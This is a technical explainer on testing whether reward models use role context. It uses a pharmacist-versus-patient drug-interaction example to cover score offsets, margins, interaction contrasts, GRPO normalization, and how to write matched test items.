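# Context-swap tests of whether reward models use role information

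## What the test asks of a reward model

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response in its context. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train another AI system, usually a large language model (a neural network trained on a large amount of text to generate text). In a context-swap test, the tester replaces the statement of who is asking, for whom, or in what relationship, keeps the request and candidate responses word for word the same, and checks whether the reward model's scores change as they should.

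### How a reward model learns

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.

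Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The label may come from a paid annotator or an expert, but often another language model supplies it, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out. Nobody writes down a correct score. The scores come out of the comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people had compared only in pairs. It holds that the further one response's score lies above another's, the more likely a judge is to prefer it. In symbols, for a prompt x and responses A and B:

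P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of one point gives about 0.73 for the higher-scoring response, and a difference of three gives about 0.95. The penalty on each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scored one point higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.31; if it scored one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31. Training lowers the total penalty by raising the scores of preferred responses and lowering those of rejected ones.

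A reward model is usually a finished language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical one, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained on human preference pairs. One pass through the data worked better than longer training.

The score can depend on a role that appears in the prompt x, because x is an input to r, but the design doesn't force it to. If the same kind of answer wins under every role in the training data, a network that ignores the role can reach the same low penalty as one that uses it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a related point about quality. When every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal but no subtle ones about truth. The textbook also describes the training as logistic regression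 on differences in reward, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of value. Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt enters the formula.

Developers use the scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Developers also use the scores to filter data, training the next model on the high-scoring responses. Best-of-N sampling can also supply data for reward modeling, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes it as a common way to construct new preference pairs. In all three uses the score stands in for a human judgment, so if it doesn't reflect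 who is asking, no later step will necessarily correct that.

### Where the role appears

A system prompt is text that the operator of an AI service gives the model to read before the user's messages. For example, a hospital might write that the assistant serves its pharmacy staff. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) credit OpenAI with introducing system prompts in 2023; other companies then adopted them.

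Under OpenAI's rules for its models' behavior, described in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level of authority that depends on its source, and the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Users still have a lot of latitude. If a user asks the model to "roast" them, it should generally do so, because the request outranks the policy against abuse. One line of context therefore makes an insult the better response, when it would ordinarily be the worse one.

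The role context is the part of the input that states who is speaking, to whom, or in what relationship. It can appear in the system prompt or in the conversation itself, as when a user begins with "I'm a pharmacist." Chat software uses "role" differently, for the labels "system," "user" and "assistant" that mark who produced each stretch of text. A "user" may be a pharmacist, a patient or anyone else, so the label alone is not enough to determine which answer would serve them.

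### A pharmacist and a patient

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take the antibiotic clarithromycin with the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin, and there are two candidate answers. The combination is not safe.

The technical answer reads: "Contraindicated. Clarithromycin is a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and raises simvastatin exposure, with a risk of myopathy and rhabdomyolysis. Suspend simvastatin for the course, or consider azithromycin if the indication allows."

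The plain answer is: "Don't take them together. The antibiotic makes the statin build up in your body, and that can harm your muscles. Call your doctor or pharmacist before the next dose. They may pause the statin or choose a different antibiotic. If you have already taken both and your muscles hurt or your urine turns dark, get medical help right away."

Both answers are correct and recommend the same next step. A hospital pharmacist checking a prescription wants the first, which explains the mechanism and names an alternative drug, while a frightened patient at home with two boxes of pills needs the second. The request is identical in both cases, so only the role context indicates which answer is better.

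Role, audience and relationship usually change together, but each can vary separately. The role is the position a person holds in the exchange, such as pharmacist or patient. The audience is whoever will read the answer. If a pharmacist asks for wording to print on a patient's discharge sheet, the role is still "pharmacist", but the plain answer is better because a patient will read it. The relationship is the connection between the two parties. A pharmacist writing to a frightened patient and a pharmacist writing to their own frightened father have the same role and a similar reader, but the professional tone that reassures the patient may seem cold to the father. Replacing "hospital pharmacist" with "frightened patient" changes the role, the audience and the reader's state of mind at once, so a tester cannot tell which of them caused a change in scores on that item.

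*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) draws on logs of real conversations, in which users often name a role to tell the system how to interpret a task and what sort of answer to produce.

### Why the better answer can change

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen calls a value judgment basic if the person who makes it means it to hold "under all conceivable circumstances," and non-basic otherwise. Lovera Nieto (2022), in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*, retells Sen's example of a person who thinks a government should not raise the money supply faster than national output. The person presumably thinks so because of a theory about inflation. The judgment is non-basic because the person might abandon it if the theory were refuted.

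Pitis and colleagues apply the distinction to preference data. Many, perhaps most, of the judgments that developers request from annotators are non-basic, because some further fact could reverse them. In their examples, the better response to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. An annotator who does not know who is asking has to imagine a user. The reward model is then trained on judgments that depend on that imagined user, with no record of who it was.

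Different annotators presumably imagine different people. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% between annotators choosing between two responses, where chance would give 50%, and offer missing context as one explanation. More context would not remove every cause of disagreement, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape these labels, and notes that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

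Putting preferences on a single scale also raises a more theoretical problem. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course, traces the practice to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantees a single utility function only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. The lecture argues that human preferences mostly do not satisfy these axioms, partly because preferences shift with context and framing. This is less of a problem for role context, because a reward model scores each response *in a context*. It can therefore represent a preference that reverses between pharmacist and patient, provided the context is in the input and the model uses it.

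Pitis and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form. Let z stand for a possible context, such as "the asker is a pharmacist," and let Δ be the utility of one response minus the utility of another. If people judge an ambiguous prompt by averaging over the contexts it might have come from, then

Δ(x) = Σ p(z given x) × Δ(x, z)

where the sum runs over the contexts and p(z given x) is the probability of each. Say that 80% of the people who ask the drug question are patients, for whom the plain answer is better by 2 points, and 20% are pharmacists, for whom it is worse by 3. With no context stated, the plain answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. Once the prompt states that the asker is a pharmacist, the average no longer matters and the plain answer should trail by 3. A reward model that still puts it a point ahead has returned its verdict on the typical asker. (The averaging is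 an idealization. Standard reward-model training combines hidden contexts by a different rule, known from voting theory as the Borda count, which roughly ranks a response by how often it would beat the alternatives.)

The paper uses this formula to derive an upper bound on a reward model's error. The bound combines the error from misjudging responses in a given context with the error from guessing the wrong context. A context-swap test concerns the first kind of error, because it provides the context explicitly and leaves little to guess.

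Sen cautioned that a judgment about particular circumstances is not shown to be non-basic by a different judgment about other circumstances. Lovera Nieto illustrates this with the judgment "On summer days, I should put on sunscreen." Recommending something else in winter does not show that judgment to be non-basic, but it would be non-basic if the speaker gave it up on learning that sunscreen cost half a month's income. Similarly, the pharmacist's different needs do not count against the judgment "The plain answer is better for a frightened patient," though it might still fail for a frightened patient who is a retired pharmacologist. Stating a role therefore removes only one source of ambiguity, and further facts could still overturn the tester's judgment about which answer is better.

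### The test in three steps

1. Fix the responses. The tester settles the wording of the technical answer and the plain answer once, and does not touch them again.
2. Swap the context. The reward model scores both answers with the pharmacist in the role context, then scores the same two answers with the patient there instead.
3. Compare the change with one predicted beforehand. For this item the tester has written down, before seeing any score, that the technical answer should come out ahead for the pharmacist and the plain answer for the patient.

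Keeping the responses fixed separates how the reward model judges from how a language model writes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* instead holds the task and grading criteria constant and has a language model write one response with an assigned persona and one without. It finds that the persona improves qualities such as expert reasoning and tone but also leads to some invented content or missed instructions. This design suits a study of how a system writes, but it would be a poor test of a reward model, because when the responses differ between conditions, a difference in score may come entirely from the text.

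The swap reveals a fault that may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training, each with a single context. If most of those comparisons involve lay readers, a model that favors plain answers for everybody would do well on them. It would also get the patient's half of the drug item right, and would fail only on the pharmacist's half, where the correct ranking of the same two answers is reversed. Pitis and colleagues built their own test pairs so that neither response is better until a context is given.

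The tester needs to make a prediction before seeing the scores, because almost any edit to a prompt will change a network's output a little, and a tester who sees the scores first can find an explanation for a change in either direction. Sometimes the right prediction is that the comparison should stay the same, for instance when the swap replaces a pharmacist in Leeds with a pharmacist in Bristol.

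Here, a reward model "attends to" a role if changing only the role changes the model's scores. The phrase does not refer to attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others. A model may put a large attention weight on the word "pharmacist" and still rank the two answers exactly as it would for a patient.

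## Which change in score to measure

The most direct way to read the drug item is to compare one answer's scores in the two contexts. The tester scores the technical answer with the pharmacist in the role context, scores it again with the frightened patient there instead, and subtracts the first score from the second. The difference is the raw shift, which is the change in one response's score when the context changes. The technical answer suits the patient less well, so its score should fall. If it does, the reward model seems to have used the role correctly.

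A technical answer may score lower under a patient's prompt even if the reward model hasn't taken the patient's needs into account. Training on comparisons teaches a reward model how far apart two responses to the same prompt should score, but not how high they should both score. The technical answer can therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to what patients need, and the plain answer may lose exactly as many.

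### Why the overall level is arbitrary

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B). Now let b(x) be an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Adding it to all the scores gives a new reward model, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x), for which

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + b(x) − r(x, B) − b(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

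Adding the same amount b(x), called a prompt offset, to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change the difference between two responses' scores. The predicted probability and the penalty on every training pair therefore stay the same, so the old and new models fit the data equally well, however large b(x) is.

The role context is part of the prompt, so the pharmacist's and patient's versions of the drug question are different prompts, and each can have its own offset. Preference data would limit the gap between the two offsets only if it included comparisons between an answer given to a pharmacist and an answer given to a patient. Standard preference data contains no such comparisons, so collecting more of it would not help.

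Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a prompt offset, and call this ambiguity a well-known under-specification. They also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model when training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their method, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on prompt offsets canceling. Their formula for the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities includes a sum over every possible response to the prompt. That sum takes a lot of computation to estimate, but the term containing it is a prompt offset, so it drops out of every comparison.

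A trained network's offsets aren't random, however. The same parameters produce the scores for all prompts, which seems to make the offsets somewhat regular. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that the average score of the responses to a prompt is partly predictable, and calls this "somewhat surprising" given how the models learn. It offers two possible explanations. Training sets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push a model toward a single scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose in the training data whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts something in common.

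The resulting levels need not match human judgment. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 34% to 64% for six open reward models, but about zero for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses. Prompt length may play a part. On single-turn prompts, all 17 released reward models checked in the paper gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves barely differed. The halves differed in more than length, but the result suggests that replacing a three-word role description with a three-sentence one might change scores simply because the prompt is longer.

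### Raw shift, margin and interaction contrast

Write x₁ for the drug question with the pharmacist in the role context and x₂ for the same question with the patient there. Let A be the technical answer and B the plain one. Three quantities can be calculated from the four scores:

- The raw shift of one response: S(A) = r(x₂, A) − r(x₁, A), and likewise for B.
- The margin in one context: M(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).
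- The interaction contrast: I = M(x₁) − M(x₂).

Adding an offset b(x₁) to both of the pharmacist's scores and b(x₂) to both of the patient's changes the raw shift of the technical answer from S(A) to S(A) + b(x₂) − b(x₁). The training data doesn't determine the difference between these offsets. Each margin stays the same because both of its scores gain the same amount, so the interaction contrast, which is a difference between margins, also stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski likewise show that when a response is moved from one prompt to another, the change in its score includes the difference between the prompts' offsets, which training on pairs leaves unidentified.

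Rearranging the four scores gives a second way to read the contrast:

I = S(B) − S(A)

The interaction is the raw shift of the plain answer minus the raw shift of the technical answer. A raw shift is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with the raw shift of another response over the same swap. Statisticians use "interaction" in this sense for how much the effect of one factor in a two-factor experiment depends on the other. In the drug item, the factors are the answer and the role.

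In the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A to B. An interaction contrast of 1.2 means that the reward model's odds in favor of the technical answer are e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as high for the pharmacist as for the patient.

### Three invented reward models

The scores below are invented for illustration. For the pharmacist, all three models score the technical answer 2.0 and the plain one 1.4. They differ only in how they score the same answers for the patient.

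| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: technical, plain | 2.0, 1.4 | 2.0, 1.4 | 2.0, 1.4 |
| Patient: technical, plain | 1.1, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.4 | 2.3, 2.9 |
| Raw shift of the technical answer | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Raw shift of the plain answer | −0.9 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Margin for the pharmacist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Margin for the patient | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

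A tester who looked only at the change in the technical answer's score would rank these models in the wrong order. That score falls most in Model 1, falls less in Model 2 and rises in Model 3, yet only Model 3 scores the plain answer above the technical one for the patient.

Model 1 scores the two answers 2.0 and 1.4, and subtracts 0.9 from both when the role is the patient. The swap changes its scores, so it uses the role in a loose sense, but the role has no effect on how it compares the answers. The model is context-blind, meaning that its ranking of the responses does not depend on the role context.

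Model 2's margin shrinks from 0.6 for the pharmacist to 0.1 for the patient, a change in the right direction that gives a contrast of 0.5. These margins correspond to predicted probabilities of about 65% and 52% that a judge prefers the technical answer. But the model still ranks the technical answer first for the patient, so its rankings are as context-blind as Model 1's. A positive contrast is therefore not enough to pass a reversal item, in which the better answer under one role is the worse one under the other. The margin must also have the right sign in each context.

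When the patient replaces the pharmacist in Model 3, the technical answer's margin over the plain answer goes from 0.6 to −0.6, as the tester predicted. The technical answer's score rises by 0.3 points, which looks like a mistake on its own, but the plain answer's score rises by 1.5. Subtracting one point from both of the patient's scores would make them 1.3 for the technical answer and 1.9 for the plain one. The technical answer would then appear to lose 0.7 points, which looks right, but the model would still have the same margins and the same fit to any set of comparisons.

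Measuring the change in margin also keeps a model from unfairly failing an invariance item, where the swapped detail is irrelevant. If moving the pharmacist from Leeds to Bristol raises both answers' scores by 0.4 points, the margin between them stays the same, so the model has treated the two cities alike when comparing answers. Whether the 0.4 points matter depends on how the scores are used.

### When the raw score matters

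An offset doesn't affect which of several responses to one prompt is chosen as the best, because it doesn't change their ranking. Offsets also don't affect a comparison of two language models by their average scores on the same set of prompts, because every offset enters both averages. But a filter for training data may keep the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers thousands of prompts. This filter compares responses to different prompts, so the offsets affect which ones it keeps.

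Suppose a developer in the invented example keeps every response that scores above 1.2. With Model 1, both answers to the pharmacist stay in the training set and both answers to the patient drop out. The next language model's training data would then show how to answer this question for a pharmacist but not for a patient, because of an offset that can't be detected by comparing responses to the same prompt.

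Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing the offsets before filtering made the selection worse. They proved that adding an offset leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. They also measured the quality of the responses that a reward model selects across prompts, using ratings that the model did not produce. Their main pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, drawn from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each reward model selected the top-scoring 30%, or 454 responses.

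To remove the offsets, they generated twelve reference responses to each prompt with two small language models, scored them with the reward model, and subtracted their average score from the score of each of the four candidates. They call this reference centering. It can't change which candidate comes first, but it gives two responses to different prompts the same score if they beat their reference averages by the same amount, even if one prompt is easy and all the answers to the other are poor.

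Raw scores selected responses with an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings 3.73. Centering lowered the average for all six core models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and the 95% interval for each loss excluded zero. It replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. Most of the change was in which prompts the responses came from. Centering selected fewer responses from prompts whose candidates people had rated highly and more from prompts whose candidates they had rated poorly. The level of the raw scores evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good answers.

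The size of the loss depends partly on the method, because an average over a few reference responses is a noisy estimate. When the researchers centered each response on other rated responses to the same prompt, the loss shrank as they used more of those responses. If the loss grows in proportion to the noise, it would still be 0.10 to 0.17 points with an unlimited number of them. Centering mostly lowered other measures of quality too. The share of selected responses that followed checkable instructions fell for all six models. The amount of key content in news summaries fell for five of the six, though for one of those five the interval included zero.

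A model trained only on pairs can have informative score levels, even though its training does not determine them. Three of the six core models were trained this way, and the two largest losses from centering were in this group. This fits the suggestion in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a network may settle on a shared scale because that helps it generalize. The loss function does not depend on whether the scale is shared, so a developer who filters data across prompts has to check that it is.

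Training on ratings, by contrast, does supervise the level. Suppose a model gives the responses to one prompt the scores r₁, r₂ and so on, and people gave them the ratings h₁, h₂ and so on. Let e = r − h be the error on each response, and ē the average error for the prompt. The usual squared-error loss then splits into two parts:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

An offset adds the same amount to every error, so it changes only the second part, the squared gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the second part correct, with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and with the second part missing. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model without the second part, and 0.11 points higher than those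 selected by the model with shuffled averages. But the model without the second part ranked responses within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, so a good result on comparisons doesn't guarantee good filtering.

These experiments change the whole prompt from one user's question to another's, rather than swapping the role while holding the request fixed. They show that score levels can be informative across different requests, but a gap between the pharmacist's scores and the patient's scores for the same two answers could still be an accident of training. A threshold chosen on one dataset is also unlikely to carry over to another. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on the related dataset HelpSteer2. In a preliminary comparison, language models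 trained on raw-filtered and centered data showed no difference, so the benefit for the final system remains unproven.

### Why GRPO ignores the offset

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning method that puts responses in competition only with other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm converts each score rᵢ into an advantage:

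advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An offset shared by every score in the group shifts the group's mean by the same amount, so it cancels in the numerator. It doesn't affect the standard deviation, which depends only on how far the scores spread around their mean. The paper presents this comparison within a group as a good match for reward models, because they too learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

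If each group contained only the two drug answers, Model 1 would give the technical answer an advantage of +1 and the plain answer −1 for both the pharmacist and the patient, so the drop of 0.9 points would have no effect. Model 3 would give the same advantages for the pharmacist but reverse them for the patient.

Dividing by the standard deviation is less helpful with Model 2. The patient's scores are 1.5 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The margin is only 0.1 for the patient, compared with 0.6 for the pharmacist, but GRPO pushes the language model toward the technical answer equally hard for both. Groups are larger in practice, which changes the advantages. If the patient's group also contained a useless answer with a score of −1.0, the technical and plain answers would have advantages of about 0.75 and 0.66, and the algorithm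 would treat them as nearly equal. The effect of a margin under GRPO depends on its size relative to the spread of the whole group's scores.

Some variants leave out the division, but subtracting the mean still removes the offset. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division for giving extra weight to questions on which the scores barely differ, and proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing. With the two drug answers, the advantages under Model 2 would be ±0.3 for the pharmacist but only ±0.05 for the patient, so the smaller margin would weaken the push toward the wrong answer without reversing it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others. For right-or-wrong rewards,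 they find that, of the two steps, only the division changes what training optimizes.

Other methods normalize over many prompts at once. In the basic version of *REINFORCE++* (2025), each batch can contain a single response to each of many different prompts, and the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt then remains in each advantage, and under Model 1 both answers to the patient would look worse than the same answers to the pharmacist. Over many samples the offset roughly averages out, because it doesn't favor one response to a prompt over another, but it makes individual updates noisier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another version of the method that subtracts the prompt's own mean first, which removes the offset before the batch normalization. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024)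 dealt with the offset by training on the difference between a response's score and the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

None of these methods removes a preference that varies among the responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested swaps of race and gender and found an offset of about 0.24 points, which GRPO cancels. It also found a smaller bonus, which GRPO doesn't cancel, for responses scored under the prompt they were written for.

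### Matching the measure to the use

If scores will be compared only among responses to the same prompt, the tester should judge the model by the margins between them and disregard shifts in the raw scores. If scores will also be compared across prompts, the tester needs both the margins and the raw scores, along with human ratings or another outside measure of quality to tell whether a difference in score level is justified.

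| Use of the scores | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | The sign of the margin in each context |
| Training with GRPO | The sign of the margin in each context, and its size relative to the spread of scores in a typical group |
| Training with Dr. GRPO | The sign and size of the margin in each context |
| Filtering responses across prompts | The margins, plus the raw scores in each context checked against outside ratings |
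| Finding out whether the role affects the comparison at all | The interaction contrast |

Developers often use one reward model for several of these purposes, and a tester may not know which. Recording all four scores for each item is safest, because they can't be recovered later from a margin or a contrast alone.

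## Writing the paired contexts and predicting the direction

To build a test item, the test writer chooses what kind of change to predict, writes two role contexts that differ in the role and as little else as possible, and justifies the prediction without relying on the reward model.

### Three types of item

A reversal item, in which the two roles call for opposite rankings, needs two good answers. If the technical answer to the drug question contained an error, the plain answer would be better in both roles, and the correct ranking would not reverse.

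Many roles change how much better one answer is without changing which one is better. For example, a comforting reply to someone in tears may be better than a practical one from either a sibling or a roommate, but by a wider margin from a sibling. For such an item, the tester predicts the sign of the interaction contrast and a positive margin in both contexts. Noise alone gives the contrast the predicted sign about half the time, so a test needs more of these items than reversal items.

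For an invariance item, where the margin should stay the same, the tester decides beforehand how much change to allow. These items help detect models whose margins change widely with any edit to the prompt, since such models would pass some reversal items by chance.

Predicting a direction, or no change, comes from CheckList, an older method for testing language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea from metamorphic testing, in which engineers who don't know a program's correct output check how its outputs relate to each other. One CheckList invariance test replaces a place name in a tweet to an airline, such as Cuba with Canada, and a sentiment model passes if its rating stays the same. A directional test adds "You are lame." to the tweet, and the model passes if its rating doesn't become more positive by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment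 model failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. The tweets didn't need labels, because each test only compares two outputs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies the same kinds of test to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

Reversal items are closer to contrast sets. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. One edit made a true caption about two chow dogs false by replacing the dogs with cats. Models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25% on some of the ten datasets. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every version right, and it likewise passes a reversal item only if it gets both contexts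 right.

They also advise experts not to look at a model's outputs while writing, since the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They point out that a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can label every similar case. Both points apply to context swaps. For example, a model that correctly handles swaps between pharmacists and patients may still fail on swaps involving nurses.

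Developers have used a similar division in training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on pairs of answers that differ in a real quality, with a winner labeled in each pair. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answer helps with that question.

### Changing only the role

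The two contexts should match in length, tone and position in the prompt. A difference in length could shift both answers' scores equally, which leaves the margin between them unchanged, but a difference in tone can change the margin. If the patient's context is chatty and the pharmacist's is formal, a reward model could score the answer that matches the prompt's style higher and pass the test without using the role.

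Words shared between a context and an answer cause a similar problem. If the pharmacist's context mentions "CYP3A4 interactions," a model can pick the technical answer because that answer also contains "CYP3A4." In the drug item as worded so far, the overlap favors the wrong answer. The plain answer tells the reader to call "your doctor or pharmacist," so it shares the word "pharmacist" with the pharmacist's context, where it should lose.

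One way to remove these differences is to use the same words in both contexts:

- The user is a pharmacist, not a patient.
- The user is a patient, not a pharmacist.

The two contexts have the same length and tone, and each answer shares the same words with both. But the model must handle "not" correctly to tell them apart. Google's sentiment model failed 76.4% of one set of CheckList's negation tests. Current models are far more capable, but a tester who sees a failure here should still repeat the item without the negation.

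The request also needs checking for wording that hints at the asker's role. "Is it safe to take clarithromycin with simvastatin?" suggests that the asker is taking the pills, which fits the patient better. "Is clarithromycin safe with simvastatin?" could come from either role.

Leaks are likely when someone writes the context while looking at the answers. For the *RMGAP* benchmark (Zhou and Li, 2026), a language model saw four answers to a request and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In one example, the request is to define armed robbery. The prompt for a terse, formal answer asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a casual one asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The first prompt specifies a property of the answer and the second specifies an audience, so they test the reward model differently. The request itself also changes, which makes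 this a looser comparison than a context swap. The benchmark also includes two paraphrases of every prompt. This precaution is worth copying because a result that holds for only one wording of a role may depend on a single word.

A difference in length between the answers can also mislead the tester. The original plain answer has 59 words and the technical one has 30. A model that strongly prefers long answers would rank the plain one first for every reader, and the tester might wrongly attribute this to how the model handles pharmacists. Matching the lengths solves this for one item. Where matching would make the answers worse, the tester can balance the whole set so that the longer answer suits the lay reader in only half of the items.

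### How explicit to make the role

A role context can name a role, describe a situation or state what a good answer should contain. Suppose a user asks for help with an equation, and one response gives a hint while the other gives the full solution. A tutor should prefer the hint, and an engineer's assistant the solution. The tutor's context could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example | What a correct ranking shows |
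|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "You are a tutor." | The model connects the role with the kind of answer it calls for |
| Scenario | "The user is working through practice problems before Friday's algebra exam." | The model infers what the user needs from the circumstances |
| Stated criterion | "Prefer answers that leave the last step to the user." | The model follows an instruction about answers |

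When the context states the criterion, a reward model could pass without having learned anything about tutoring. This version tests instruction following more than knowledge of what a role requires, but it is still a useful check. If the model ranks the two responses incorrectly even with the criterion stated, its failure with the role label alone doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of tutors.

The bare label requires the most knowledge and resembles what developers often write. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions. A label also leaves the most room for disagreement about the right answer, since some tutors do give full solutions, and adding a scenario reduces that disagreement.

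Whether the context is a scenario or a criterion affects results. Pitis and colleagues tested nine models with both, and all nine agreed with the expected ranking less often when given only the scenario, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Human agreement was 97% for criteria and 95% for scenarios, so unclear scenarios probably explain little of the models' drop.

Their rules for scenarios are a good starting point. A scenario should be specific, make sense on its own, be at most 100 words long and imply the criterion without mentioning it. The last rule is hard to keep. In their published sample, the criterion calls for "verified nutritional facts and historical data" about pineapple on pizza, and the scenario describes a student who wants "credible nutritional information and historical context." A model could pass that item by matching topics. The tester can check for this by asking someone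 who has seen only the scenario to guess the criterion. If the guess repeats the scenario's words, the scenario needs rewriting.

### Grounds for the prediction

The tester needs a reason to believe that the technical answer is better for the pharmacist, and written professional rules can provide one. A US regulation published by govinfo requires the medication guides that patients receive to use "nontechnical, understandable language." According to CustomsMobile's *Content and format of a Medication Guide*, which reproduces the rule, a guide must not conflict with the drug's professional labeling but need not use the same wording. The drug item likewise presents consistent facts in two styles.

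A rule like this is public and exists independently of any reward model. But it applies to printed guides rather than chat answers, and it doesn't cover what a pharmacist should receive. Rules also tend to set minimum standards, which both answers in a good reversal item may meet.

Experts can supply more detail. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 physician-curated criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and marks 1,496 of them as professional-facing. A tester could ask clinicians to write separate criteria for the pharmacist's and the patient's version of one question, then count how many each answer meets. The clinicians should write the criteria before seeing the answers, or they may just describe the answer they like.

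Blind human judgments test the prediction most directly. Each judge sees the request, one role context and the two answers in random order, and picks the better answer. No judge sees both contexts, because one who did could guess that the choice is supposed to change. The choice of judges also matters, because pharmacists know what a pharmacist needs, while patients can say which answer they understand but may not notice that it leaves out a warning.

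Labels written by a language model are much cheaper, and large test sets depend on them. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both the items and the expected rankings. The human agreement rates of 97% and 95% come from blind checks of 100 samples. With 95 correct out of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. For RMGAP, two models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%.

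Model labels can also depend on how the tester asks for them. In another experiment, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences on behalf of five invented users. When the same model scored the answers one at a time with the same user profiles, its rankings matched its labels only 74% of the time. Two other models matched those labels about 80% of the time. A reward model trained on labels from a language model may also share that model's assumptions about pharmacists, in which case high agreement would reflect only those shared assumptions. Testers should therefore use blind human judgments to decide the direction of the most important items and use model labels to extend the set.

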